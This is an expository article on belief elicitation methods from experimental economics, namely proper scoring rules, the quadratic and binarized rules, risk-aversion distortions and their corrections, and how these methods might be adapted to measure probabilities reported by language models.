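# Belief elicitation methods from experimental economics applied to language models

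## Why economists pay for beliefs, and what a language model offers instead

Belief elicitation means finding out what probability a person assigns to an event. Experimental economists, who study decisions under rules they set themselves, have worked on it for decades. In most of their methods, the subject's payment depends on both the probability she states and what then happens, under a rule that makes it best for her to state the probability she actually believes. Researchers can put the same questions to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It is less clear how to interpret the answers, because the methods rely on payment and a model usually receives none.

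### One event, one subject

A student who has just finished a quiz might have a credence of 0.6 that she scored in the top half of the room. Her credence is her degree of belief in an event, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The experimenter cannot observe it directly, only her reported belief, which is the probability she states when he asks. Her report may differ from her credence for ordinary reasons.

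A subject asked for her belief may not bother to think. Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, the slides of a graduate course at Ohio State University, lists studies in which unpaid subjects fell back on default values such as 50 or 100 percent. She may also want to look more confident than she is, or to excuse her own behavior. If she had just kept money she could have shared in a game, for example, she might predict that other players would be ungenerous too. Or she may misread the question. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of the field, cite evidence that people generally cannot convert between probabilities, percentages and frequencies. They also describe subjects who were asked for a range that would almost surely contain the true value, but gave one that contained it about half the time, apparently because they thought this was a sensible balance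 between precision and accuracy.

Economists can't infer people's beliefs from their choices alone, because choices also reflect preferences. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A generous offer may come from a generous proposer, or from a selfish one who expects the other player to reject anything less. Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, take this example from the economist Charles Manski to show that proposers with very different preferences and beliefs can make identical offers. The accuracy of a revealed belief, the probability an observer infers from choices, therefore depends on the observer's assumptions about what the chooser wants.

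### From bets to scoring rules

The oldest remedy is a bet. If the student's credence that she is in the top half is 0.6, she should pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she is. The highest price she will pay therefore reveals her credence. The idea dates from the decade in which subjective probability took shape. According to Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey defined probability as degree of belief in a 1926 essay, published posthumously in 1931. Émile Borel had anticipated him in 1924, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave a similar definition in lectures in Paris in 1935.

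Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that de Finetti meant betting as a way to measure opinions, though readers often take him to have defined probability as betting behavior. On this reading, the opinion exists before the bet, and the bet can measure it inaccurately. De Finetti worried about this because the value of money to a person does not rise in proportion to the amount, and people may care too much or too little about a bet. He also worried that a bettor facing a bookmaker may do better by hiding her real odds. For that last reason, he later replaced the bookmaker with a scoring rule, a formula that pays according to the report and the outcome alone. His rule was a variant of one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier had published in 1950 to give weather forecasters a reason to state their honest opinion about rain.

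Berkovitz makes two further points that apply to any subject, human or not. If a subject has never thought about the event before the experimenter raises it, the offer of a bet prompts them to form a probability rather than revealing one they already had. A bet on an event that nobody can verify never pays out, so it cannot reveal what the subject believes.

Some formulas that reward accuracy still give people a reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose the experimenter pays the student *r* dollars if she is in the top half and 1 − *r* dollars if she is not, where *r* is her reported probability of being in the top half. If her credence is 0.6 and she reports it truthfully, she can expect 0.6 × $0.60 + 0.4 × $0.40 = $0.52. If she reports 1, she can expect $0.60. Anyone whose credence is above one half can likewise expect to earn the most by claiming certainty.

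A proper scoring rule is a formula without this defect. Write *S*(*r*, 1) for the payment if the event occurs and *S*(*r*, 0) for the payment if it does not. A subject with credence *p* who reports *r* can expect

*p* · *S*(*r*, 1) + (1 − *p*) · *S*(*r*, 0),

and the rule is proper if reporting *r* = *p* makes this sum as large as it can be, whatever *p* is. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. The definition takes for granted that the subject cares only about the expected amount of money, an assumption that causes most of the trouble with the earliest rules.

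The American statistician Leonard Savage worked out the general theory in a 1971 paper. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a commentary on the paper's last section, notes that the paper grew out of at least ten years of discussion with de Finetti and came out a month after Savage's death. Healy, in the *ExpEcon Methods* lecture on belief elicitation, explains the theory as a menu of bets. If the menu has two items, $100 if the event occurs and $100 if it does not, a student's choice shows only whether her credence is above or below 0.5. Adding a sure $75 sorts credences into three bands, because the sure sum beats both bets for anyone between 0.25 and 0.75. Adding a bet that pays $91 if the event occurs and $51 if it does not, together with its mirror image, makes five bands, and the $91/$51 bet is best for credences between 0.6 and 0.85. With enough items, each credence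 has its own best bet. A scoring rule is a menu of this kind in which a person chooses a bet by reporting a number.

The mathematics is short. Draw each item as a straight line showing its expected payment at every possible credence. The subject takes whichever line is highest at her own credence, and the upper edge of all the lines is a convex curve, *G*. Savage's result is that a rule is proper exactly when its lines are tangents to such a curve. In formulas,

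*S*(*r*, 1) = *G*(*r*) + (1 − *r*) · *G*′(*r*) and *S*(*r*, 0) = *G*(*r*) − *r* · *G*′(*r*).

Someone with credence *p* who reports *r* then expects *G*(*r*) + (*p* − *r*) · *G*′(*r*), which is the height at *p* of the tangent to *G* at *r*. Because *G* is convex, its tangents never rise above it, so she can expect at most *G*(*p*), which she gets by reporting *p*. Any convex curve yields a proper rule, so there are many proper rules.

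### Incentive compatible, on paper and in practice

Economists soon adapted the theory. Holt (1979), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probability Distributions and Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, gave a general procedure that included several known scoring rules as special cases. Later designs were meant to work without the assumption about money. Some replaced the cash payment with a chance of winning a fixed prize, and others had the subject choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds. Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a page of practical advice, now recommends eliciting the probability of an event with a list of such choices, which the experimenter explains in the opening instructions and keeps off the screen where the subject answers.

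All these designs aim to be incentive compatible, a term from mechanism design meaning that truthful reporting is the subject's best choice. In *Incentive Compatible Experiments*, Healy defines this for experiments in general. Whatever preference the subject might have, she must strictly prefer what she receives for a truthful answer to what she would receive for any untruthful one. Healy warns that when an experiment contains more than one decision, a subject's ranking of the prizes does not determine how she ranks the packages or lotteries of prizes that the experimenter hands out, so the designer has to make an assumption about that second ranking. Any method is therefore incentive compatible only for subjects whose preferences fit its assumptions.

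Real subjects may not be of that kind, or may not see which report serves their interest. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, therefore proposed a stricter standard. A method is behaviorally incentive compatible if people who know the incentives report truthfully. They proposed two weak conditions for this. Telling subjects about the incentives should make truthful reports more common. And when people choose directly among the payments on offer, with no mention of beliefs, most should pick the one that is best in theory. The binarized scoring rule, then popular in the field, failed both conditions in their experiments. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), extended this conclusion to the most popular methods generally. The question is still open, because Healy ran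 similar questions with a different screen layout and did not find the same misreporting.

### Beliefs the experimenter already knows

An experimenter can tell whether a subject has misreported her credence only by knowing what that credence is. The standard solution is to induce a belief by telling the subject the chances, or showing her data that determine them, so that the experimenter knows what she ought to report.

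Danz and colleagues showed students at the University of Pittsburgh a red urn and a blue urn. Each held five balls, with more red balls in the red urn than in the blue one. The computer picked one urn, and the students knew the chance, out of ten, that it was the red one. They reported the probability that the computer had picked the red urn, first from that information alone and then after each of two draws from the chosen urn. The correct first report was the chance shown on the screen. The correct later reports follow from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. For example, suppose the initial chance of the red urn is 3 in 10, and the red urn has four red balls while the blue urn has one. After one red draw, the correct report is 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.63.

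Both versions have a weakness. When the chance is on the screen, the subject can just repeat it, and Healy thinks that asking people for the probability that a fair coin lands heads mostly makes them suspicious. When the subject has to calculate the chance, a wrong report may come from bad arithmetic and tell us little about the method. Schlag and colleagues add that people may treat a stated chance differently from a hunch about what another person will do. They still consider direct induction the least problematic benchmark. The alternatives they review compare reports with how often events occur, with the subject's own actions, or with the requirement that the probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to one. Each alternative assumes away some of the errors, such as overconfidence, that experimenters elicit beliefs to find. Recovering an induced belief is therefore a necessary test of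 a method, but perhaps not a sufficient one.

An answer that is easy to copy is less of a problem when the experimenter compares treatments. If subjects correctly repeat "3 in 10" when they know nothing about the payment rule, but stop doing so once they learn it, the payment rule caused the change. Experimenters can make the same comparison with a language model, where it is nearly essential. A model that writes 30 percent after a prompt containing "3 in 10" has shown only that it can copy, and one that gets 0.63 may be reproducing a textbook exercise from its training data. Copying or recall does not easily explain a shift in the number when only the description of the incentives changes.

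### Four ways to get a probability from a language model

A person gives the experimenter a number or a choice. An experimenter can get more from a language model because of how it produces text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one. A researcher who wants to measure a model's belief about the chance of rain has four options.

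A researcher can ask a language model for a probability, and the model writes a number, such as "70 percent". This is the direct counterpart of a human subject's reported belief, and it can be careless or conventional in the same way.

**The probability of an answer token.** The researcher asks "Will it rain?", allows only yes or no, and reads the probability that the model computed for "yes" before it generated an answer. Some companies that sell access to a model don't provide these probabilities.

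A researcher can measure **the frequency of an answer** by asking the same yes-or-no question many times and counting the responses. If 70 of 100 runs give "yes", the standard error is between four and five percentage points. If the model answers immediately and the sampler doesn't alter its probabilities, the frequency estimates the token probability. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the frequency averages over many lines of reasoning, while the token probability at the end of a single run reflects only that run's reasoning.

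In a choice among bets, the researcher describes one prize that depends on rain and another that depends on a lottery with known odds, then asks the model which it would take. The researcher can infer a belief about the chance of rain from the choice, called a revealed belief, but only by assuming something about what the model wants.

A token probability is the probability that a model gives a particular answer, which can be far from the probability it assigns to the event. People may mistake it for the model's real credence because the model did not have to put it into words. If a model is told that a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and is asked which way the next toss will go, the sensible reply is always "heads". The token probability of "heads" would then be close to 1, and so would its frequency over repeated runs, even if the model understood the coin's odds correctly.

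While a model learns to continue text, training scores it by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Schlag and colleagues list this formula among the proper scoring rules, so training pushes the token probabilities toward honest forecasts. But these are forecasts of the next token in a document, which is a different event from the one a researcher asks the model about. Later training, which turns the model into an assistant, changes these probabilities again.

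Among the economic methods, scoring rules and methods in which the subject spreads her belief over a range of outcomes need written numbers, while price lists and other comparisons with lotteries need choices. In each case, the subject must be able to choose her answer based on what it will earn. A model does not choose its token probabilities or answer frequencies this way. A researcher can score them afterward, which is a good way to judge a forecaster but gives the model no reason to report one thing rather than another. They can still supplement the economic methods by showing how firmly a model makes a given choice. For example, a model that takes the bet on rain in 55 runs out of 100 makes that choice less firmly than one that takes it in all 100.

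### Asking again, and paying nothing

Experimenters cannot make a person forget how a scoring rule works, so Danz and colleagues needed separate groups of students, about sixty per treatment, to compare people who knew the incentives with people who did not. The same limitation leaves experimenters unsure whether asking for a belief changes the decision that follows it. Schlag and colleagues reviewed the studies on this question and found them contradictory.

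This difficulty largely goes away with a language model. A researcher can ask the same question with and without the scoring rule, or before and after a decision, as often as the budget allows. Each question can be asked in a fresh context, a new conversation in which the model sees none of its earlier answers. However, a thousand runs of one model are still observations of a single subject, so they don't show how another model would answer.

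Experimenters can pay human subjects, but they usually can't pay a language model. The Pittsburgh students earned $20.08 on average for a session of a little over an hour. A prompt can promise a model the same $8 prize the students were playing for, but usually nobody draws the lottery, and the model has no means of receiving the money. Such a promise is a stated incentive, a score or payment that the prompt describes but nobody applies. Economists argue that telling the truth is best because of what follows from it. With a stated incentive, that argument depends entirely on the model's tendency to act as if the description were true.

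People also answer unpaid questions about their beliefs. Household surveys, for example, ask about events that will not resolve for years, if ever, and typically use no scoring rule. But a scoring rule may be useful even without payment. Schlag and colleagues report an old observation by the psychologist Charles Vlek that even hypothetical payoffs may push subjects to think in a particular way and bring their aims closer to the experimenter's. A scoring rule in a prompt could work similarly, as a precise instruction about the kind of answer the researcher wants. If so, it should help most where the plain question was ambiguous.

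The closest equivalent to real payment is a trained incentive, where developers use the score as a reward during training. The score then has real consequences, because reports that score well become more likely in future. But the training also changes the model, so the researcher is no longer measuring quite the same model they started with. Paying a student $8 for a good report doesn't create this problem, because the experimenter is still measuring the belief of the same student.

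## The quadratic scoring rule and the problem of risk aversion

The quadratic scoring rule is Brier's formula from 1950. It starts from a full score of 1 and deducts the squared distance between the report and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A report of *r* therefore earns

*S*(*r*, 1) = 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event occurs, and *S*(*r*, 0) = 1 − *r*² if it does not.

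Under the quadratic scoring rule, a student who reports a probability of 0.8 that she scored in the top half of the room earns 0.96 if she did and 0.36 if she did not. A report of 1 earns 1 if she did and 0 if she did not. A report of 0.5 earns 0.75 either way. Most of the rule's problems with human subjects come from this riskless option, because risk-averse subjects move their reports toward 0.5.

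### Why the true credence scores best

A subject with credence *p* who reports *r* expects to score

*p* · [1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *r*²).

The derivative with respect to *r* is 2*p*(1 − *r*) − 2(1 − *p*)*r*. It is positive when *r* is below *p*, negative when *r* is above *p*, and zero only at *r* = *p*. Multiplying out the expected score gives a more informative version:

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

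Only the last term depends on the report, so misreporting lowers the expected score by the square of the error. The incentive to avoid small errors is therefore very weak. If a full score is worth $20, a report that is off by 0.1 costs 20 cents on average. This weakness is hard to avoid, since Healy shows that any other proper rule with scores between 0 and 1 gives a weaker incentive at some credence.

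### What concave utility does to the report

The derivation assumes that the subject wants as much money as possible on average. Most people are risk averse, and will give up a little average income to avoid a large gap between good and bad outcomes. Economists represent this with a utility function *u* that is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before. The subject then maximizes *p* · *u*(*S*(*r*, 1)) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*S*(*r*, 0)), and her best report satisfies

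*r*/(1 − *r*) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] · [*u*′(1 − (1 − *r*)²) / *u*′(1 − *r*²)].

The left side is the odds she reports, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds she believes. The last fraction is the value to her of one more dollar if the event occurs, divided by its value if it does not. If her utility is linear, the fraction is 1 and she reports truthfully. If her utility is concave and she reports more than one half, she is richer when the event occurs, so an extra dollar is worth less to her then. The fraction falls below 1, and she reports lower odds than she believes. For unlikely events, she reports higher odds than she believes for the same reason.

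A person with a credence of 0.8 and square-root utility, *u*(*x*) = √*x*, does best by reporting about 0.74. Her credence corresponds to odds of 4. At a report of 0.74, the ratio of her marginal utility at the higher payment to that at the lower one is about 0.70, and 4 × 0.70 is about 2.8, which matches the odds of 0.74. If the full score pays a dollar, an honest report earns her 96 cents if the event happens and 36 cents if it doesn't, while a report of 0.74 earns 93 or 45. The lower report insures her against the unlikely outcome. She gives up three cents in the likely case to gain nine in the unlikely one, and her average earnings fall by less than half a cent.

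Other departures from expected value maximization can add to the distortion. In the lecture *Extracting Knowledge Using Decision Principles*, Wakker, Offerman and colleagues (2009) describe a subject whose credence is 0.75. Square-root utility lowers her best report to 0.69. If she also underweights fairly high probabilities, as many people do, it falls to 0.61. If she also dislikes bets whose chances are unknown, it falls to 0.52 under assumptions that Wakker and colleagues consider plausible. A report near 0.5, which looks like ignorance, could therefore come from someone who thinks the event is three times as likely to happen as not.

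### Larger payments, larger distortions

According to Healy, Savage suggested keeping the payments small, because any smooth utility function is nearly straight over a small enough range. Armantier and Treich (2010) show in *Eliciting Beliefs*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2013, that smaller payments do not always reduce the distortion. If a subject judges the payment without adding it to her wealth and has square-root utility, multiplying every payment by ten leaves the fraction in the formula unchanged. For other utility functions, larger payments can worsen or reduce the distortion, depending on whether her relative risk aversion (roughly, her aversion to gambling a given share of her income) rises or falls as income grows.

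They tested this in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where a research budget can fund incentives that are large relative to local incomes. The 301 subjects, in seven treatments, were all current or former university students. For each of thirty events about the roll of two ten-sided dice, such as "the number is between 1 and 25", subjects picked one of 149 rows in a table. Each row listed a payment if the event occurred and a payment if it did not. The quadratic rule determined these payments, but the experimenters never asked subjects for a probability. At the end, the experimenters drew one event, rolled the dice and paid each subject according to the row she had picked for that event.

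Three of the treatments differed only in their payments. The top payment in the high treatment was slightly more than a new graduate's average monthly salary. Subjects in the hypothetical treatment used the same table as the high group, but knew they would get 3,000 francs whatever they chose. The results below are for the ten simplest events.

| Treatment | Largest payment in the table (CFA francs) | Slope of reports against true chances | Reports near 0 or 1, out of ten |
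|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4,000 (about $9) | 0.74 | 1.1 |
| High | 40,000 (about $88) | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Hypothetical | 40,000, not paid | 0.90 | 2.1 |
| *Truthful reporting* | | *1* | *2* |

The slope measures how much the average report rises with the true chance, at the point near one half where reports and chances agree. In the high treatment, the average report rose by only about three percentage points when the true chance rose by ten. Two of the events had chances of 3 and 5 percent, but almost nobody who could win a month's salary gave a report that extreme.

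For language models, the most useful comparison is between the high and hypothetical groups. Both groups saw the same numbers, but the distortion nearly vanished when the money was imaginary. The unpaid reports were noisier, with random scatter of about 13 percentage points, compared with 11 in the control group and 10 in the high group. Unpaid subjects also more often ranked a more likely event below a less likely one. Armantier and Treich conclude that hypothetical payoffs may be preferable for researchers who can tolerate noise better than bias.

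Two more treatments gave subjects a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event occurred. A risk-averse subject should respond by reporting a lower probability, since that moves some of her scoring-rule income to the case where she gets no bonus. Subjects did lower their reports, especially for likely events, but by less than the theory predicted. With the smaller bonus, reports should have been accurate when the true probability was 25 percent, but they were accurate at about 43 percent. Any risk-averse forecaster has a similar incentive to hedge when the event affects her own income, whether or not the experimenter knows that it does.

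### Would the logarithmic rule do better?

Armantier and Treich prove that risk-averse subjects shade their reports toward one half under every proper rule that pays the same for either outcome when the report is one half, not just the quadratic rule. This includes the logarithmic rule, the best-known alternative, which gives a score of ln *r* if the event occurs and ln(1 − *r*) if it does not. The derivative of its expected score is *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is again zero only at *r* = *p*.

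The quadratic and logarithmic rules differ most for reports near 0 or 1. Suppose an event occurs after one subject gave it a probability of 0.01 and another gave it 0.001. The quadratic rule gives them nearly the same scores, 0.020 and 0.002. The logarithmic rule gives them −4.6 and −6.9, and a subject who had reported 0 would score minus infinity. Experimenters can't collect an infinite penalty, so they have to cap the loss or forbid the most extreme reports. A blogger at Decision Science News recalls hearing that Ron Howard, a decision scientist at Stanford, scored multiple-choice exams with the logarithmic rule, and wondering whether one confident mistake meant a score of minus infinity for the whole exam.

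The quadratic rule also suits people who answer in round numbers. If a subject may report only multiples of ten percent and her credence is 4 percent, her best report under the quadratic rule is 0 percent, the nearest available number. Under the logarithmic rule, her best report is 10 percent, because reporting 0 risks an infinite loss. Healy notes that the quadratic rule and its rescaled versions are the only proper rules that always make the nearest available number the best report.

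### Measuring the distortion and undoing it

If the formula can't prevent the distortion, an experimenter can pay subjects in chances of winning a prize, or measure the distortion and subtract it. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, measured and subtracted it with 21 subjects in Amsterdam. The subjects first watched series of coin tosses and reported the probability that the coin tended to repeat its last result. Then they made nine choices, each from a list of 21 gambles. The gambles had the same payments that the quadratic rule gives for reports of 0, 5, 10 percent and so on, but a ten-sided die set the chances. A subject who picks the gamble for a 70 percent report when the die gives an 80 percent chance shows that she shades an 80 percent belief down to a 70 percent report.

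The correction uses these choices to infer a subject's credence from a report. One subject's choices corresponded on average to a report of 62.5 percent when the chance was 60 percent, and to 77.5 percent when it was 70 percent. A report of 70 percent is halfway between the two, so Sonnemans and Offerman inferred a credence of 65 percent. They had to drop three subjects whose choices moved in the wrong direction as the chance rose. The correction changed little for the rest, with 79 percent of the corrected values within five percentage points of the report.

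Offerman, Sonnemans and two colleagues, the same economists behind the lecture, developed this into a general method with five steps in *A Truth-Serum for Non-Bayesians* (2009).

1. Choose events with known chances, spread from near 0 to near 1. The team used two ten-sided dice and every multiple of 5 percent.
2. Have the subject report a probability for each one, under the same scoring rule and payments as in the main task.
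3. Plot her reports against the known chances to get her response curve, *R*(*p*).
4. Have her report a probability *r* for the event of interest, whose chance nobody knows.
5. Find the known chance at which the curve reaches *r*, and take that as her corrected belief.

The experimenter never has to estimate the subject's utility function. Solving the earlier formula for her true odds gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = [*r*/(1 − *r*)] · [*u*′(1 − *r*²) / *u*′(1 − (1 − *r*)²)],

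and everything on the right depends only on *r*. Whatever her utility function, two events that get the same report must have the same credence behind them. The argument also survives if she weights probabilities unevenly.

Wakker and colleagues applied this method to 93 students, who answered 72 questions about the prices of unnamed stocks and then the dice questions. Subject 25 reported a probability of 0.75 that a certain stock would end in a given range. The same subject also reported 0.75 for a dice event with a chance of 0.70, so the corrected belief about the stock was 0.70. The method can correct exaggerated reports like this one as well as shaded ones.

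To check the results, the team asked about two neighboring price ranges and about the two combined. The probabilities for the separate ranges should add up to the probability for the combined range. The subjects' answers didn't, and the correction removed less than half of the discrepancy. Wakker and colleagues attributed the rest to ambiguity attitude, a preference for or against unknown chances, which dice questions can't measure because their chances are known. The corrected number is therefore a matching probability, the known chance that the subject treats as equivalent to the event. It equals her credence only if she is indifferent to ambiguity.

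The students reported exactly one half for about 15 percent of the dice questions, when it was correct for 5 percent, and the experimenter cannot tell apart the different credences that led to that report. Smooth risk aversion doesn't explain this bunching, because it implies a curve that always rises, with no flat section. Armantier and Treich found a further difficulty, that the curve depends on the kind of known chance. Their subjects' slope was 0.74 for a number between 1 and 100, but 0.49 when the event concerned the sum of two dice and 0.56 when a coin toss first decided which of two events counted, although the true chances were the same in all three sets. A report of 0.60 would translate into a credence of about 0.64 using the first slope and 0.70 using the second, and these results don't show which slope is right for a stock price.

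The 2001 Amsterdam correction probably made so little difference because the payments were small. Subjects could earn at most about 56 US cents per question and were paid for every question. In the 2009 experiment, students paid for every answer also needed less correction than students paid up to €20 for one randomly chosen question, although both groups earned about €15 on average. But paying for many questions also makes total earnings depend less on luck, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of small payments from that of frequent ones.

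### Applying the correction to a language model

A researcher could ask a model the dice questions and the real questions under the same stated rule, each in a fresh context, and use the curve fitted to its dice answers to correct its real ones. But the dice questions may be too easy. A model given "a number from 1 to 100" and "75 or less" can answer 75 percent without taking the payments into account. Its curve would then be straight, and the correction would change nothing, even if the model distorted its reports about stock prices. The payment table from Ouagadougou is a better design because it makes the model choose between sums of money and never asks for a probability. But a model may still recognize the quadratic rule in the table and work out which row honest reporting requires.

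The curve would also have to be stable. Repeated runs can average out random variation. If a model's reports vary by ten percentage points, averaging a hundred runs gives the mean to within about one point, which is enough to detect a shift from 0.80 to 0.74. But repetition does not help if the curve changes when the researcher rewords the prompt, reverses the rows or replaces a single roll with a sum of dice. A researcher should therefore measure the curve under several such changes and use the correction only if the results agree.

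It is unclear why a model would have curved utility over a score it never receives. The correction can undo any steady distortion, whatever its cause, but the justification for applying a curve measured on dice to stock prices is that the same attitude to money shaped both sets of reports. If the model's caution about stock prices is a habit of phrasing that it doesn't apply to dice, the dice curve doesn't measure it. The Ouagadougou results give reason for doubt, since even people showed little risk aversion when the money was imaginary.

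Two comparisons would help to settle whether risk aversion is distorting a model's reports. The researcher can first ask for the probability with no scoring rule in the prompt. If the model reports 0.74 for a known chance of 0.80 both with and without the rule, utility over the score can't be the cause. The researcher can then add a bonus of one full point if the event occurs. For a chooser with square-root utility and a credence of 0.80, the bonus lowers the best report from 0.74 to about 0.68. A chooser who cares only about the average score should still report 0.80. If the model's reports shift as the formula predicts across many chances and bonuses, the researcher has some reason to treat its utility as curved and apply the correction. A model that stays at 0.80 needs no correction for risk aversion, though it might be following the textbook advice to report honestly without weighing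 the scores.

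## The binarized scoring rule and why explaining it made reports worse

Correcting reports for risk aversion means asking many extra questions and assuming that a subject treats money the same way whether the event concerns dice or stock prices. Experimenters can avoid both problems by paying subjects in chances of winning a single prize. Hossain and Okui (2013) developed this idea in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, and many experimenters soon preferred their method to the quadratic rule. Danz and colleagues then found that students misreported more often when they knew exactly how the method determined their pay.

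### One prize and a random number

To elicit the probability of an event, the experimenter proceeds in four steps.

1. The subject reports a probability *r*.
2. The experimenter finds out whether the event occurred and calculates the squared error of the report, which is (1 − *r*)² if it did and *r*² if it did not.
3. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
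4. The subject wins the prize if the random number is larger than the squared error. Otherwise she gets nothing, or a smaller prize.

If a student reports 0.8 and the event occurs, her squared error is 0.04, so the random number exceeds it and she wins 96 percent of the time. If the event does not occur, her squared error is 0.64 and she wins 36 percent of the time. These chances of winning equal her scores under the quadratic rule, 0.96 and 0.36, which that rule pays in money.

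Risk aversion drops out because the subject can end up with only two amounts. Write *W*(*r*) for her overall chance of winning when she reports *r*. Her expected utility is

*W*(*r*) · *u*(prize) + [1 − *W*(*r*)] · *u*(nothing) = *u*(nothing) + *W*(*r*) · [*u*(prize) − *u*(nothing)].

The last bracket is a positive constant for anyone who wants the prize, so she does best by maximizing *W*(*r*), her chance of winning it. That chance equals her expected score under the quadratic rule, which is highest when she reports her credence. The curvature of her utility between the two amounts doesn't matter, because she never receives an amount in between.

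*Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) traces the combination of lottery payments with the quadratic rule to papers from 1987 and 1990. Hossain and Okui generalized the method. An experimenter can replace the squared error with another measure of error to elicit, for example, a median instead of a probability.

The subject faces two lotteries in a row. First the event occurs or doesn't, and then the random number decides whether she wins. The argument still makes one substantial assumption, that she combines the two into one overall chance, which economists call the reduction of compound lotteries. Harrison and colleagues prove that a subject who does this will report truthfully even if she overweights small chances and underweights large ones, as long as she still ranks a higher overall chance above a lower one.

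A subject who does not combine the stages may act just like a risk-averse one. If she values each of the two chances separately, in proportion to its square root, her best report for a credence of 0.8 is about 0.74, the same as under the quadratic rule for someone with square-root utility.

The reward for getting it right is also small, as the table shows for a student whose credence is 0.8.

| Report | Chance of winning if the event occurs | Chance of winning if it does not | Overall chance |
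|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If a participant's credence is 0.8, reporting 0.7 instead lowers her overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents on average when the prize is $8. Her chance falls by 5 points if the event occurs and rises by 15 points if it doesn't. That looks like a good trade to anyone who forgets that the event is four times as likely to occur as not. The temptation grows with confidence. Someone with a credence of 0.99 who reports 0.89 raises her chance of winning from 2 to 21 percent in the unlikely case, and lowers it by only about one point in the likely case.

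### Better than the quadratic rule

In the working paper behind the article, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), Hossain and Okui describe an experiment with 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw the mix of red, blue and black balls in an urn and reported how likely a drawn ball was to be a certain color. After ten practice rounds, students answered one paid question under each rule. If everyone had reported truthfully, the slope of reports against true chances would have been 1. It was 0.84 under the quadratic rule and 0.92 under the binarized rule. More risk-averse students shaded their reports more under the quadratic rule, but not under the binarized one.

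The students saw both rules, so they may have guessed what the experimenters were looking for. Hossain and Okui also excluded some reports. According to *Replication* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2020), one of their criteria excluded any report more than 20 percentage points from the true chance, unless it lay between that chance and one half. Erkal and her coauthors repeated the comparison with 120 subjects in Melbourne, kept every report, and compared people who had so far seen only one rule. Risk-averse subjects missed the true chance by an average of 9 percentage points under the binarized rule and 15 under the quadratic rule. For the others, the average error did not differ significantly between the rules.

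Harrison and colleagues tested beliefs that subjects had to form for themselves. Their 138 subjects watched a cage of 100 red and white balls spin for ten turns, without knowing the mix, and answered a single question about it. The quadratic rule paid 68 of them up to $50. The other 70 earned points, each worth a one percent chance of $50. On average, reports were 14.2 percentage points away from 50 in the money group and 18.7 in the points group. The points group's reports were also closer to the actual number of red balls. Correcting the money group's reports for risk aversion, which the experimenters estimated from other people's lottery choices, made them match the points group's.

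But in the session where only 17 balls were red, the points group's average report was about 31, or 27 without one subject who reported 100. The experiment can't show whether these subjects misjudged the cage or saw it correctly and still reported something closer to one half. None of these studies tested whether subjects would have reported more truthfully without knowing the payoffs.

### What students did when they saw the payoffs

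Danz and colleagues tested this in the Pittsburgh experiment by varying what they told students about the payoffs. Every student knew about the $8 prize, and the instructions assured them that an accurate guess gave the best chance of winning it. One group also saw on screen the two chances of winning for whatever report they were considering. A second group saw these chances and had a calculator that combined them into an overall chance. A third read a description of the random draw but saw no numbers, and a fourth learned nothing more about the payoffs.

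The results below are for the first guess in each round, when the correct answer was on the screen. A false report is any number other than that answer. The last two columns cover only the rounds in which the answer was 20, 30, 70 or 80 percent.

| What students knew | False reports, all rounds | False reports, answer not 50% | Reports moved toward 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs on screen | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
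| Payoffs and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Description without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Nothing about payoffs | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Among the students who saw the payoffs, 85 percent gave at least one false report in ten rounds, and their false reports were off by about 17 percentage points on average. Danz and colleagues fitted a simple model in which each report is a weighted average of the true chance and a central value. When the true chance was 20 or 80 percent, the estimated weight on the central value was 0.29, which implies an average report of about 71 percent for an 80 percent chance. One student explained afterward that they had stayed at 50 percent because it guaranteed a 75 percent chance of the prize, and another thought this was the way to make the most money.

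The task itself was not too confusing, since half of the students who knew nothing about the payoffs gave the correct number in every round, compared with 15 percent of those who saw the payoffs. The calculator removed the pull toward the center, but false reports remained common. Based on these differences, Danz and colleagues attribute about 38 percent of the false reports in the payoff group to the task, 25 percent to a failure to combine the two lotteries, and 37 percent to something else about the incentives. These shares are rough because each group had about 60 students.

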